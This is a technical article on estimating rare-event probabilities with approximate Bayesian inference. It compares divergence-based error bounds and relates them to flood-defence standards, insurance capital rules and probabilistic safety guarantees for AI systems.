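# Estimating Small Tail Probabilities with Approximate Bayesian Inference

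## The probability to be estimated and the limit it must meet

Bayesian inference uses a probability distribution to describe what someone knows about unknown quantities, and updates it with each new observation. For most realistic models nobody can compute the updated distribution exactly, so practitioners approximate it with random draws, a simpler fitted distribution, or a formula. These approximations often give good averages and typical ranges. They are much less dependable for tail probabilities, which are the probabilities of events far from typical outcomes, here usually one in a thousand or smaller. Engineers, insurers and regulators need tail probabilities because many of the events they most want to prevent are rare.

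Consider someone who must decide whether to permit an action and who has two theories of how the world would respond. Under theory A the action does harm with probability 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. Under theory B it does harm with probability 0.1. The evidence strongly favours A, which has probability 0.999, and leaves B with 0.001. The overall probability of harm is the average over the two theories, weighted by the probability of each:

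0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁴

Almost all of this probability comes from B; A contributes about one part in 100,000. If an approximation leaves out B and gives A all the weight, its estimate is 10⁻⁹, too low by a factor of 100,000. The same approximation is accurate for ordinary events, because leaving out B changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001. If rain tomorrow has probability 0.5 under A, the full average lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005, whatever B implies about rain. Checking the approximation against everyday outcomes would therefore not reveal the error.

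The example illustrates an argument about catastrophic risks that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they wrote, the result is conditional on the expert's argument being sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may be flawed, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. If the chance of such a failure is far larger than the calculated probability, the calculated figure is suspect. Theory B represents such a failure in the example.

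### Terms

A theory's *prior* is its probability before the data come in. Its *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of the same products over all theories gives the *posterior*, the theory's probability once the data are in. With τ for a theory and D for the data:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′)

If A and B began with equal priors, the data must have been 999 times as probable under A as under B. Further data would change the posterior. If someone could repeat the action under identical conditions, each harm-free repetition would be about 0.9 times as probable under B as under A, so 44 in a row would cut the odds of B by a factor of roughly 100. That would bring the overall probability of harm just under one in a million, but the harm could occur in any of the 44 repetitions.

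In most applications the unknowns are continuous parameters, such as the average and spread of yearly flood levels, so the sum in the denominator becomes an integral over all of them. That integral is usually the reason exact inference is infeasible.

The *posterior predictive probability* of a future event H averages the event's probability over the posterior:

P(H | D) = Σ P(H | τ) P(τ | D)

In the example it is 10⁻⁴. Taking A alone, as the single best-fitting theory, gives what statisticians call a plug-in estimate, here 10⁻⁹.

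An *event* is a set of outcomes, and its definition must specify which outcomes count. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that block an AI system's action when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. It represents harm as a variable equal to 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Real events are harder to define. According to *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (Dutch Expertise Network for Flood Protection, 2017), flooding in the legal sense requires deaths or substantial economic damage, but in practice assessors can treat an area as not flooded if the water stays below an average depth of 0.2 metres across a neighbourhood. The period covered matters as much, because risk accumulates. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent running a 0.1 risk at each of 25 steps comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

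The *absolute error* of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value, and the *relative error* is that difference divided by the true value. In the two-theory case the absolute error is only about −0.0001, while the relative error is almost −100%. The relative error of an underestimate can never fall below −100%. If the true value is 10⁻⁴, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has a relative error of −99% and an estimate of 10⁻⁹ has a relative error of −99.999%, so the two look alike. The ratio of the estimate to the true value distinguishes them better, because it is 10⁻² for the first and 10⁻⁵ for the second.

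### Draws, fits and formulas

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates the posterior with a long list of random draws. The algorithm moves step by step from one set of values for the unknowns to another, under rules which ensure that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The user then averages the event's probability over the draws. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) notes that modern versions use the slope of the posterior density to move faster. The proportions are guaranteed only in the long run, and every actual run is finite. Even 1,000 independent draws from the two-theory posterior would miss B in about 37% of runs (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and each of those runs would estimate the event's probability as 10⁻⁹. MCMC draws are correlated, so a run of the same length is usually more likely to miss B.

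Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a family of manageable distributions, such as all normal distributions, and a computer searches for the member with the smallest divergence from the posterior. A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. The review *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) says the advantage is speed, chiefly for problems with many unknowns or very large data sets. If the family cannot match the posterior's shape, however, more computing does not remove the resulting error. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* warns that, with the usual divergence, the fit understates how widely the posterior spreads. *Maximum-a-posteriori estimation with Bayesian confidence regions* (2016) adds that a fit can have nearly the right mean and still give poor ranges of plausible values because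 of errors in the tails, and that users generally find it hard to tell when this has happened.

Analytic formulas avoid most of the computing. The oldest is Laplace's method, which finds the peak of the posterior and approximates the logarithm of the density around it with a parabola. This gives a normal distribution centred on the peak, and the sharper the peak, the narrower the distribution. Theory supports the method when data are plentiful, because many posteriors then approach a normal shape. *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) notes that with limited data, posteriors are often noticeably lopsided, and a symmetric curve fits them badly. Tail events pose a further difficulty because the curvature at the peak gives no information about a second, smaller peak far away. In a continuous problem, a theory like B would appear as such a peak.

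### Probabilistic programs as world models

Many people use these methods through software. A *probabilistic program* draws random values as it runs and can treat observed data as constraints on those draws. A program for a levee might first draw the parameters that govern yearly peak water levels from their prior, then condition on the recorded peaks, then draw next year's peak and the levee's strength, and return "breach" if the water level exceeds the strength. The probability that the program returns "breach" is a posterior predictive probability. Tools such as Stan and Edward take such a program and run the inference automatically, with MCMC or a variational fit, so a user can get a tail probability without having thought about which approximation produced it.

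The same formalism can describe much larger systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term *world model* for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, and they consider probabilistic programs a promising way to write one. A program can combine random uncertainty, ordinary code and components learned from data, and people can read it. Their example world model for an autonomous car covers the other road users, the road layout, the weather and the passengers' preferences. Scenic, a language built for driving scenarios among other things, can express such a model. Experts could write the programs by hand, and language models could draft them for systems too complicated for that, though Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would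 provide. A machine-learned model tested for whether it gives enough credence to established scientific models is at level 2 of 5, and one that domain experts have fully audited is at level 3.

Inference can also run over the programs themselves. A and B in the opening example would then be two programs, which may fit the data to different degrees, and the quality of the answer would depend on whether the inference method kept B.

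### Where small limits come from

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI systems to give quantitative guarantees of the kind that society expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone cannot supply them. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This evidence is weak, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would still complete the million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one per million would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars.

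Their alternative, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The *world model* describes what would follow from the system's actions. It may return a set of probability distributions when nobody can justify choosing just one. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. In the formal definition, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The *verifier* computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. When the number is a probability of harm, the permissible set runs from zero up to a *harm threshold*, the largest acceptable probability. Dalrymple and colleagues propose no value for this threshold, but they want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

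They grade the strength of the verifier's answer from 0 to 10. Level 6 covers probabilistic inference that converges if it runs forever, which includes an ordinary MCMC estimate. Level 8 requires a known limit on the remaining error after a finite run. Level 9 requires a *sound upper bound*, a number that the true probability, relative to the world model, provably does not exceed. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, although their basic definition also admits an estimated bound that converges only in the long run. MCMC can therefore satisfy the basic definition, but an ordinary run does not reach level 8. A variational fit or a Laplace approximation generally meets neither requirement, because its error need not shrink with more computing.

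Sound bounds already exist for narrow problems. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, bound the probability that an AI agent breaks a security policy when the policy relies on fallible parts, such as a detector of personal data. Their bound holds whatever the correlations between the parts. Correlations can change the probability of failure by several powers of ten. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses, both fail together once in a million uses when the failures are independent, but once in a thousand when they always coincide. In mid-2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that such techniques could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable general systems.

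Even a sound bound is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 1,000 steps, the real failure probability could be as high as about one in a thousand, however small it is in the model.

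Other fields have worked to numerical limits for decades. In *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) treat flood defence and insurance as one problem, in which failure occurs when a random quantity exceeds a level that someone can set, such as the height of a levee or an insurer's capital. For the Dutch coast, they cite limits between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability that the water exceeds the design level. Those limits go back to a commission that weighed the cost of stronger defences against the reduction in risk after the 1953 storm surge killed 1,836 people.

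Since 2017 Dutch law has limited the probability of flooding itself, separately for each stretch of levee. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, one basis for these limits is that nobody behind the levees should face a yearly probability of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000, a level the government's Delta Programme aims to reach everywhere by 2050. Dividing that figure by the probability that a flood kills a person who is present, and by the share of people who have not left in time, gives the permitted yearly probability of a flood. In a large deep polder, where a flood kills about 1% of those present, the limit without any evacuation is 1 in 1,000. In a small deep polder that fills quickly, mortality can reach 10%, which tightens the limit to 1 in 10,000. Where many lives or much property are at stake, the law sets stricter limits, down to 1 in 1,000,000.

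The limits change when costs change. Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2025), a notice in the Dutch official gazette, contains a draft decree that amends the entries for seven stretches of flood defence and is set to take effect in January 2026. One of them is a storm surge barrier on the Hollandsche IJssel river. The decree lowers its permitted probability of failing to close when needed from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500, because a more reliable barrier costs far less than the levee work it makes unnecessary.

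The Dutch standards also use a Bayesian interpretation of probability. A calculated flood probability includes the engineers' uncertainty about the soil under a levee, so new measurements can change the probability even if the levee itself doesn't change. It is in effect a posterior predictive probability, though it isn't called that.

European insurers face a looser limit. Under the rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, an insurer's required capital must correspond to a 99.5% confidence level over one year, so losses may exceed it with a probability of at most 0.5%, or one year in 200.

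In both fields, the probability limit is too small to check from the data alone. Dutch engineers have perhaps a hundred years of records from which to estimate the water level that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years. Gerrard and Tsanakas write that a catastrophe insurer may have data on only a few tens of losses. The estimate therefore has to rely on a model, and the inference method determines how much of the model's uncertainty the estimate reflects.

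For limits like these, an estimate must first get the order of magnitude right. The Dutch legal limits mostly rise in steps of about three (1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and so on), so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can put a levee in the neighbouring class. An error of a factor of two matters only when the true probability is already close to the limit. Overestimates cost money, because levees are raised and insurers hold capital unnecessarily. An upper bound that is a thousand times too high is still sound, but it will rule out actions that are well within the limit. Underestimates can be worse. With a limit of one in a million, the action in the opening example is a hundred times too dangerous, but the approximation without theory B puts its probability a thousand times below the limit.

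## Which measures of accuracy limit the error in a small probability

An estimate must have a limited relative error to get the order of magnitude right. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on optimisation under extreme risks, accepts an estimate if its relative error is within a chosen tolerance. An estimate of zero fails this test for any tolerance below 100%, however small the true probability is. Most published guarantees for approximate inference limit other quantities, such as the error in the posterior mean or the largest absolute error in any probability. Many of them put no useful limit on the relative error of a tail probability.

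### How small errors grow in the tail

Suppose a quantity's posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fitted normal distribution has the right mean but a variance of 0.9. The fit is *underdispersed*, meaning narrower than the posterior. It therefore underestimates the probability of exceeding any threshold above the mean, by a factor that depends on how far out the threshold lies.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | True probability | Fitted probability | Factor of underestimation |
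|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.8 |

The pattern follows from the normal density. Far from the centre, the probability of exceeding z is roughly the density at z divided by z. The true density falls as exp(−z²/2) and the fitted one as exp(−z²/(2 × 0.9)). Dividing one by the other gives

factor ≈ exp(r z²/2), with r = (1 − 0.9)/0.9 ≈ 0.11

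Here r is the missing variance as a share of the fitted variance. The logarithm of the factor is therefore rz²/2, which grows with the square of the distance. At 3, 5 and 6 standard deviations the formula gives factors of 1.6, 4.0 and 7.4, slightly less than the table because it omits a constant factor of about 1.05. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within a factor of two, the variance has to be accurate to about 6%. For one in a billion, it has to be accurate to a little under 4%.

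The effect of an error in the mean grows more slowly with distance into the tail. Shifting the mean by s standard deviations changes the probability beyond z standard deviations by a factor of about exp(sz), so a shift of 0.1 changes it by a factor of 1.4 at three standard deviations and 1.9 at six.

These rules assume that the posterior is normal and that the fit is wrong only in its mean or variance. Suppose instead that the fit is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the true posterior has 0.9999 of its mass in N(0, 1) and 0.0001 in N(10, 1). This is a continuous version of the opening example, with the small lump in place of theory B. The lump moves the mean from 0 to 0.001 and the variance from 1 to 1.01. The true probability of exceeding 6 is 10⁻⁴ and the fit gives 10⁻⁹, which is too low by a factor of 100,000. For a 1% variance error at six standard deviations,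 the rule above gives a factor of only 1.2.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Let P be the true posterior, Q the approximation and A an event. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events. It follows at once that

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q)

If an approximation Q gives event A a probability of 10⁻⁶, and its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.01, the true probability of A can be anything from zero to 0.010001. Moving 1% of the probability mass from outside A to inside it reaches the upper end, and changes no event's probability by more than 0.01. Total variation therefore limits the absolute error but not the relative error. Guaranteeing a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% would require a total variation distance of about 10⁻⁷.

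As Helin and Kretschmann (2021) point out in *Non-asymptotic error estimates for the Laplace approximation in Bayesian inverse problems*, total variation distance bounds the error in the average of any bounded function, not just in the probability of a single event. A posterior predictive probability is such an average, because the event's probability under each parameter value lies between 0 and 1. Its absolute error is therefore at most the total variation distance. Total variation does not bound the error in a mean in this way. For example, moving 1% of the mass a million units away shifts the mean by 10,000, but the total variation distance is at most 0.01.

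In its simplest version, the *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn Q into P. By Kantorovich duality, it also equals the largest difference between a function's averages under Q and P, among all functions that are nowhere steeper than slope 1. The function f(x) = x has slope 1, so the distance bounds the error in the mean. It does not bound the error in an event's probability, because that probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1. If Q puts all its mass at 5.999 and P puts all of it at 6.001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.002, yet the probability of exceeding 6 is 0 under Q and 1 under P.

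A safety margin repairs part of this. Pair a draw X from P with a draw Y from Q so that the average distance between them is the Wasserstein distance W. X can exceed 6 only if Y exceeds 6 − m or the two differ by at least m. A difference that large has probability at most W/m, so

P(X > 6) ≤ Q(Y > 6 − m) + W/m

In the example with the distant lump, W is 0.001. The best choice of m is a little over 2, which gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the true probability. This is within a factor of five of the true value, but most of the bound comes from the additive term W/m, which stays the same however rare the event is under Q.

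### Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and the density ratio

Divergences that compare the two densities as a ratio can do better, depending on how they average it. Forward KL averages log(P/Q) over the true posterior, and reverse KL averages log(Q/P) over the approximation (all logarithms here are natural). To see what either implies for one event, group all outcomes into two classes, A and everything else. Grouping outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so a forward KL of 0.01 implies

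P(A) log[P(A)/Q(A)] + (1 − P(A)) log[(1 − P(A))/(1 − Q(A))] ≤ 0.01

If Q(A) = 10⁻⁶, the largest P(A) that satisfies this is about 1.6 × 10⁻³. The limit is loose because the logarithm grows slowly. When the true probability is a thousand times the estimate, log[P(A)/Q(A)] is only about 7.

Reverse KL, the usual objective in variational inference, gives an even looser bound. It exchanges P and Q, so the term for A is weighted by Q(A), which is one in a million, and that term hardly matters. The other term is approximately −log(1 − P(A)), and keeping it at or below 0.01 allows a true probability as high as about 0.01. In this respect reverse KL is no better than total variation.

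The *chi-squared divergence* is the average, over Q, of (P/Q − 1)², with P/Q the ratio of the densities. Squaring makes a large ratio expensive. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(χ² Q(A))

With a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁶, the true probability is at most about 10⁻⁴. The bound shrinks as the event gets rarer, but only as the square root of Q(A). Guaranteeing 10% relative accuracy at Q(A) = 10⁻⁶ would require a chi-squared divergence of 10⁻⁸.

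The strongest condition limits the log density ratio at every point. If the ratio's log lies between −0.01 and 0.01 everywhere, P's density is at most about 1.01 times Q's. Integrating both densities over A shows that P(A) is at most about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. The relative error is at most about 1% for every event, however rare.

The table shows all of these measures for the two examples. In the variance example, the truth is N(0, 1) and the fit is N(0, 0.9). In the lump example, the truth includes the distant lump and the fit is N(0, 1).

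| Measure | Variance 10% too small | Distant lump missing | Largest P(A) if the measure is 0.01 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein | 0.041 | 0.001 | no limit |
| Reverse KL | 0.0027 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0.0029 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0062 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 0.0001 |
| Largest log density ratio | infinite | infinite | 0.00000101 |
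| *Underestimation at 6* | *factor of 8* | *factor of 100,000* | |

The fit that misses the lump scores much better than the other fit on total variation, Wasserstein distance and reverse KL, and about the same on forward KL. It scores clearly worse, as it should, only on chi-squared.

All the bounds in this table except the Wasserstein one also apply to posterior predictive probabilities of future events, including estimates as small as 10⁻⁶. This is because drawing a future outcome from each parameter value, by the same rule under P and Q, cannot increase total variation, KL, chi-squared or the largest ratio. For Wasserstein distance, *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) also requires that the predictive distribution change at a limited rate as the parameter changes.

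### Rényi divergence and bounds made for rare events

Forward KL, chi-squared and the largest log ratio all belong to one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = log(average over Q of (P/Q)^α) / (α − 1)

As α falls to 1 it becomes forward KL. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz, turns any order into a bound on a probability:

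P(A) ≤ [e^(D_α) Q(A)]^((α − 1)/α)

Even when the divergence is very small, the upper bound on P(A) exceeds Q(A) by a factor of about Q(A)^(−1/α). With a divergence of 0.01 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10⁻³ at order 2, 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at order 5, 4 × 10⁻⁶ at order 10 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at order 100. At order 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument above gives a sharper bound of 10⁻⁴ because it uses the near agreement of P and Q. Exchanging P and Q gives a lower bound on P(A), but that bound depends on D_α(Q‖P). Someone worried about underestimating harm needs the upper bound, which depends on D_α(P‖Q).

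Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, obtained this inequality as a special case of a more general formula and developed it for rare events. They intended it for problems where the true distribution is known but intractable, so that a tractable substitute supplies Q(A), and for problems where the true model is uncertain and Q is the best guess. They note that the corresponding formula based on KL divergence is not useful for rare events.

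Suppose, for example, that Q describes 100 independent outcomes as N(0, 1), while each follows N(0.1, 1), and the event is that their average exceeds 0.5. Q gives the event a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The forward KL between the two models, summed over the 100 outcomes, is 0.5, which by itself only guarantees that the true probability is below about 0.045. The Rényi bound with the best order, about 5.5, gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true value. The divergence and the logarithm of the event's probability both grow in proportion to the number of outcomes, so the Rényi bound stays informative as the event gets rarer.

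The divergence can be infinite, however. Atar and colleagues' formula for two normal distributions implies that D_α(P‖Q) is finite only if Q's variance exceeds (α − 1)/α times P's. When the fitted variance is 10% too small, this holds for orders below 10, which are enough to give a useful bound. For example, the fitted probability of a value more than six of P's standard deviations above the mean is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tightest bound from these orders is that the true probability is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and its actual value is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

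Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, worked out the best order in general and when no order helps. The upper bound becomes trivial (P(A) ≤ 1) once the forward KL exceeds −log Q(A), because a distribution with all its mass inside A can have a forward KL of exactly −log Q(A). For an event with Q(A) of one in a million, this threshold is 13.8.

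Dupuis and colleagues also studied how quickly the logarithm of a small probability changes as a model parameter changes. The standard bound on this rate, the Cramér-Rao bound, grows as 1/√P(A), so it is nearly useless for rare events. For an upper-tail event with probability one in a million under a normal distribution, a relative error in the variance changes the log probability by 11.8 times that error. The Cramér-Rao bound on this multiple is 707, and the bound from Dupuis and colleagues is 15.5. Because their bound holds for every event at least that probable, a 1% variance error in a normal model can change the probability of any such event by roughly 16% at most. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell and Dupuis, 2019) extends the approach to sets of alternative models that differ in their tails, and its applications include battery failure.

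### Guarantees for variational and Laplace approximations

Using any of these inequalities requires knowing the size of the divergence. For normal approximations, fairly complete results now exist, but mostly for the weaker measures.

Katsevich and Rigollet (2023), in *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference*, analysed how well the normal distribution that minimises reverse KL approximates the posterior. With d unknowns and n observations, the total variation error is of order d/√n, the error in the covariance is of order (d/√n)² and the error in the mean is of order (d/√n)³, the last two relative to the posterior's spread. The theorem requires the posterior to have a single dominant peak and to be sufficiently smooth around it. For 10 unknowns and 10,000 observations, d/√n is 0.1. Ignoring constants that depend on the posterior, the mean is then off by about 0.001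 standard deviations and the variance by about 1%, but the total variation error is still about 0.1.

The accuracy of the mean and covariance does not extend to tail probabilities. Minimising the divergence cancels the error terms that would affect linear and quadratic functions, and the largest remaining term is a cubic polynomial. In one dimension it is proportional to x³ − 3x, which is about a hundred times larger at six standard deviations than at one. For general functions, the error bound is proportional to the larger of 1 and the function's standard deviation. The indicator of a rare event has a standard deviation far below 1, so the bound stays at order d/√n. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ with 10 unknowns would take around 10¹⁶ observations.

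Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior*, bound the error of the normal distribution centred at the posterior's peak. Users can compute the bounds from the actual data without knowing the true parameter. The bounds cover total variation, Wasserstein distance and a third distance that controls covariances, because total variation alone controls neither means nor covariances. They apply to some posteriors with heavy tails, such as logistic regression with a Student's t prior. But for a tail event, they give only an additive error or the version with a safety margin. Kasprzak and colleagues write that comparable bounds are scarce for other methods. They knew of bounds for variational inference only in the normal case, and for popular MCMC algorithms such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only when the posterior's log density is concave.

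The assumptions behind a theorem sometimes imply more about the tail than the theorem does. To bound total variation, Helin and Kretschmann assume that the log posterior falls away from its peak at least δ times as fast as the log density of the Laplace approximation, for some δ between 0 and 1. The posterior density is then at most a fixed multiple of the density of a wider normal distribution with the same centre and 1/δ times the covariance. If the Laplace approximation also gets the posterior's normalising constant nearly right, that multiple is about δ^(−d/2), where d is the number of unknowns. For four unknowns and δ = 0.8, the posterior probability of any event is therefore at most about 1.6 times its probability under the wider distribution. The assumption is hard to verify because it must hold everywhere, and a second peak far away could violate it.

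Huggins and colleagues show that a variational fit can have a small divergence and still have large errors. In one example, a standard normal approximates a Student's t distribution with just over two degrees of freedom. The reverse KL divergence stays below 0.12, but the true variance can be arbitrarily large. The true probability of exceeding 6 is about 0.013, while the normal approximation gives 10⁻⁹. In another example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is below 0.4, but the mean and variance are both arbitrarily wrong. Even so, by the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, that divergence limits the true probability of an event estimated at 10⁻⁶ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

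One way to limit the error in an approximation's means and variances uses the *evidence*, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Variational methods can compute a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of the evidence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is at most twice the gap between these bounds. This limit and the spread of the approximation together give a limit on the Wasserstein distance, in the version that averages squared distances. If that distance is at most ε, the approximation's mean and each of its standard deviations are within ε of the true values.

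Huggins and colleagues report a divergence bound of 1.6 and a Wasserstein bound of 15 for one fit to a standard test problem about treatment effects in eight schools. The actual errors were much smaller, 0.14 for the mean and 0.03 for the standard deviations. They do not consider tail probabilities, but their divergence bounds imply limits on the true probability of an event. With a bound of 1.6, an event estimated at 10⁻⁶ could have a true probability of up to 0.002. Their most accurate fit, in a small regression problem, had a bound of 0.006, which still allows a true probability of up to about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

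Another weakness is that Huggins and colleagues estimate both bounds on the evidence using draws from the approximations. In the example with the distant lump, 1,000 draws from N(0, 1) would almost certainly all land where the ratio of true to fitted density is 0.9999. The estimated gap would be zero, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 82.

More flexible families do not remove the problem. Plummer (2025), in *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises*, proves that variational families that mix infinitely many simple distributions can closely approximate a wide range of posteriors. The guarantees for the resulting inferences are mainly in total variation and a related distance. If the posterior's tails are heavier than any the family can produce, forward KL stays above a positive minimum, however flexible the family is otherwise.

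An absolute error bound helps if it shrinks along with the probability. Wagner (2021), in *On efficient methods and error bounds for rare event estimation*, proved such a bound for engineering failures that depend on the numerical solution of a differential equation. Earlier work had bounded the absolute error in the failure probability by the error of the numerical solution. Wagner's bound behaves like that error multiplied by a first-order estimate of the failure probability, under conditions that include a convex set of failure states. The result does not cover errors in a posterior, because it takes the distribution of the inputs as exact and the approximation affects only which inputs count as failures.

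### Samplers that control the density ratio

Some algorithms limit the density ratio itself for *log-concave* distributions, whose log density never curves upward. These distributions, such as the normal and exponential, have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially fast.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, define the infinity-distance between two distributions as the largest absolute value of the log of their density ratio. They were motivated by differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data. Under its strictest form, changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. This limit applies to every event, however rare, so a bound on total variation or KL divergence cannot guarantee it.

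The algorithm starts from an ordinary sampler with a total variation guarantee on a bounded region. It adds a small random displacement to the draw, stretches the result slightly away from the centre, and discards points that land outside the region. The displacement spreads any misplaced mass over a small ball, which limits how much that mass can distort the density at any one point. The log density has a limited slope, so the same smoothing barely changes the correct part of the density.

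For this to work, the original total variation error must be extremely small, and it must shrink exponentially as the number of unknowns grows. With 10 unknowns, a region that fits between balls of radius 1 and 10, a maximum slope of 1 and a target of 0.01, the formula gives a limit of roughly 10⁻⁶⁷. The underlying sampler can reach this accuracy because its running time grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Earlier methods needed time proportional to 1/ε² for an infinity-distance of ε.

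*A Unified Complexity Bound for Logconcave Sampling* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) gives some of the fastest guarantees of this type. Its algorithm alternates between adding normal noise to the current point and drawing a new point from the target distribution, weighted towards the neighbourhood of the noisy point. The algorithm needs a *warm start*, an initial distribution reasonably close to the target. *Faster Logconcave Sampling from a Cold Start in High Dimension* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) gives a quicker way to produce one than earlier methods.

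The 2026 guarantee limits how far the sampler's density can exceed the posterior's, so the sampler cannot overstate any event's probability by more than a factor of e^ε. It can still understate one by up to about ε in absolute terms, which matters for safety. The infinity-distance of Mangoubi and Vishnoi limits errors in both directions. In practice, the possible understatement is easy to reduce because the computation required grows only with powers of log(1/ε). Setting ε to 10⁻⁸ limits the understatement to about 1% of a one-in-a-million probability, and log(1/ε) is then only four times what it is at ε = 0.01.

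These guarantees describe the distribution of a single draw, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability by counting still takes millions of draws. The two-sided guarantee covers only a bounded region, so truncating an unbounded posterior requires a separate bound on the discarded mass. Log-concavity is the more serious restriction because it rules out a second peak, so no guarantee of this kind applies to the posterior with the distant lump.

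## Averaging over uncertain parameters instead of fixing them

Estimating a small probability from a fitted model requires choosing between a plug-in estimate, which fixes the parameters, and the posterior predictive probability, which averages over them. The two usually differ little for ordinary events, but in the far tail they can differ by orders of magnitude, even when the posterior is exact.

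Suppose that n past losses follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean λ, so that a loss exceeds a with probability e^(−a/λ). The best-fitting λ is the average past loss, x̄, and the plug-in estimate is e^(−a/x̄). Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi (2023), in *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates*, start instead from a prior proportional to 1/λ, a standard choice for an unknown scale, and average over the posterior:

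P(X > a | D) = (1 + a/(n x̄))⁻ⁿ

With 20 past losses and a threshold 13.8 times their average, the plug-in estimate is 10⁻⁶ and the predictive probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio of the predictive probability to the plug-in estimate grows without limit as the threshold rises, because the plug-in estimate falls exponentially while the predictive probability falls only as a power of the threshold.

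### Why the average is usually larger

In this example the plug-in estimate treats the loss rate 1/λ as exactly 1/x̄ and gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of exceeding the threshold. If the true rate is 30% lower, the probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, and if it is 30% higher, the probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The average of these two is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 32 times the plug-in estimate. The average is higher because the lower rate adds far more than 10⁻⁶ to the probability, while the higher rate can reduce it by at most 10⁻⁶.

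A function is *convex* if its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over any distribution is at least the function's value at the distribution's mean. Tail probabilities are usually convex in the parameters once the threshold is far enough out.

The exponential tail probability is convex in the rate 1/λ everywhere, but convex in λ only where the threshold exceeds 2λ. With the prior above, the posterior mean of the rate is exactly 1/x̄, so averaging over the posterior gives a higher estimate than plugging in 1/x̄ at every threshold.

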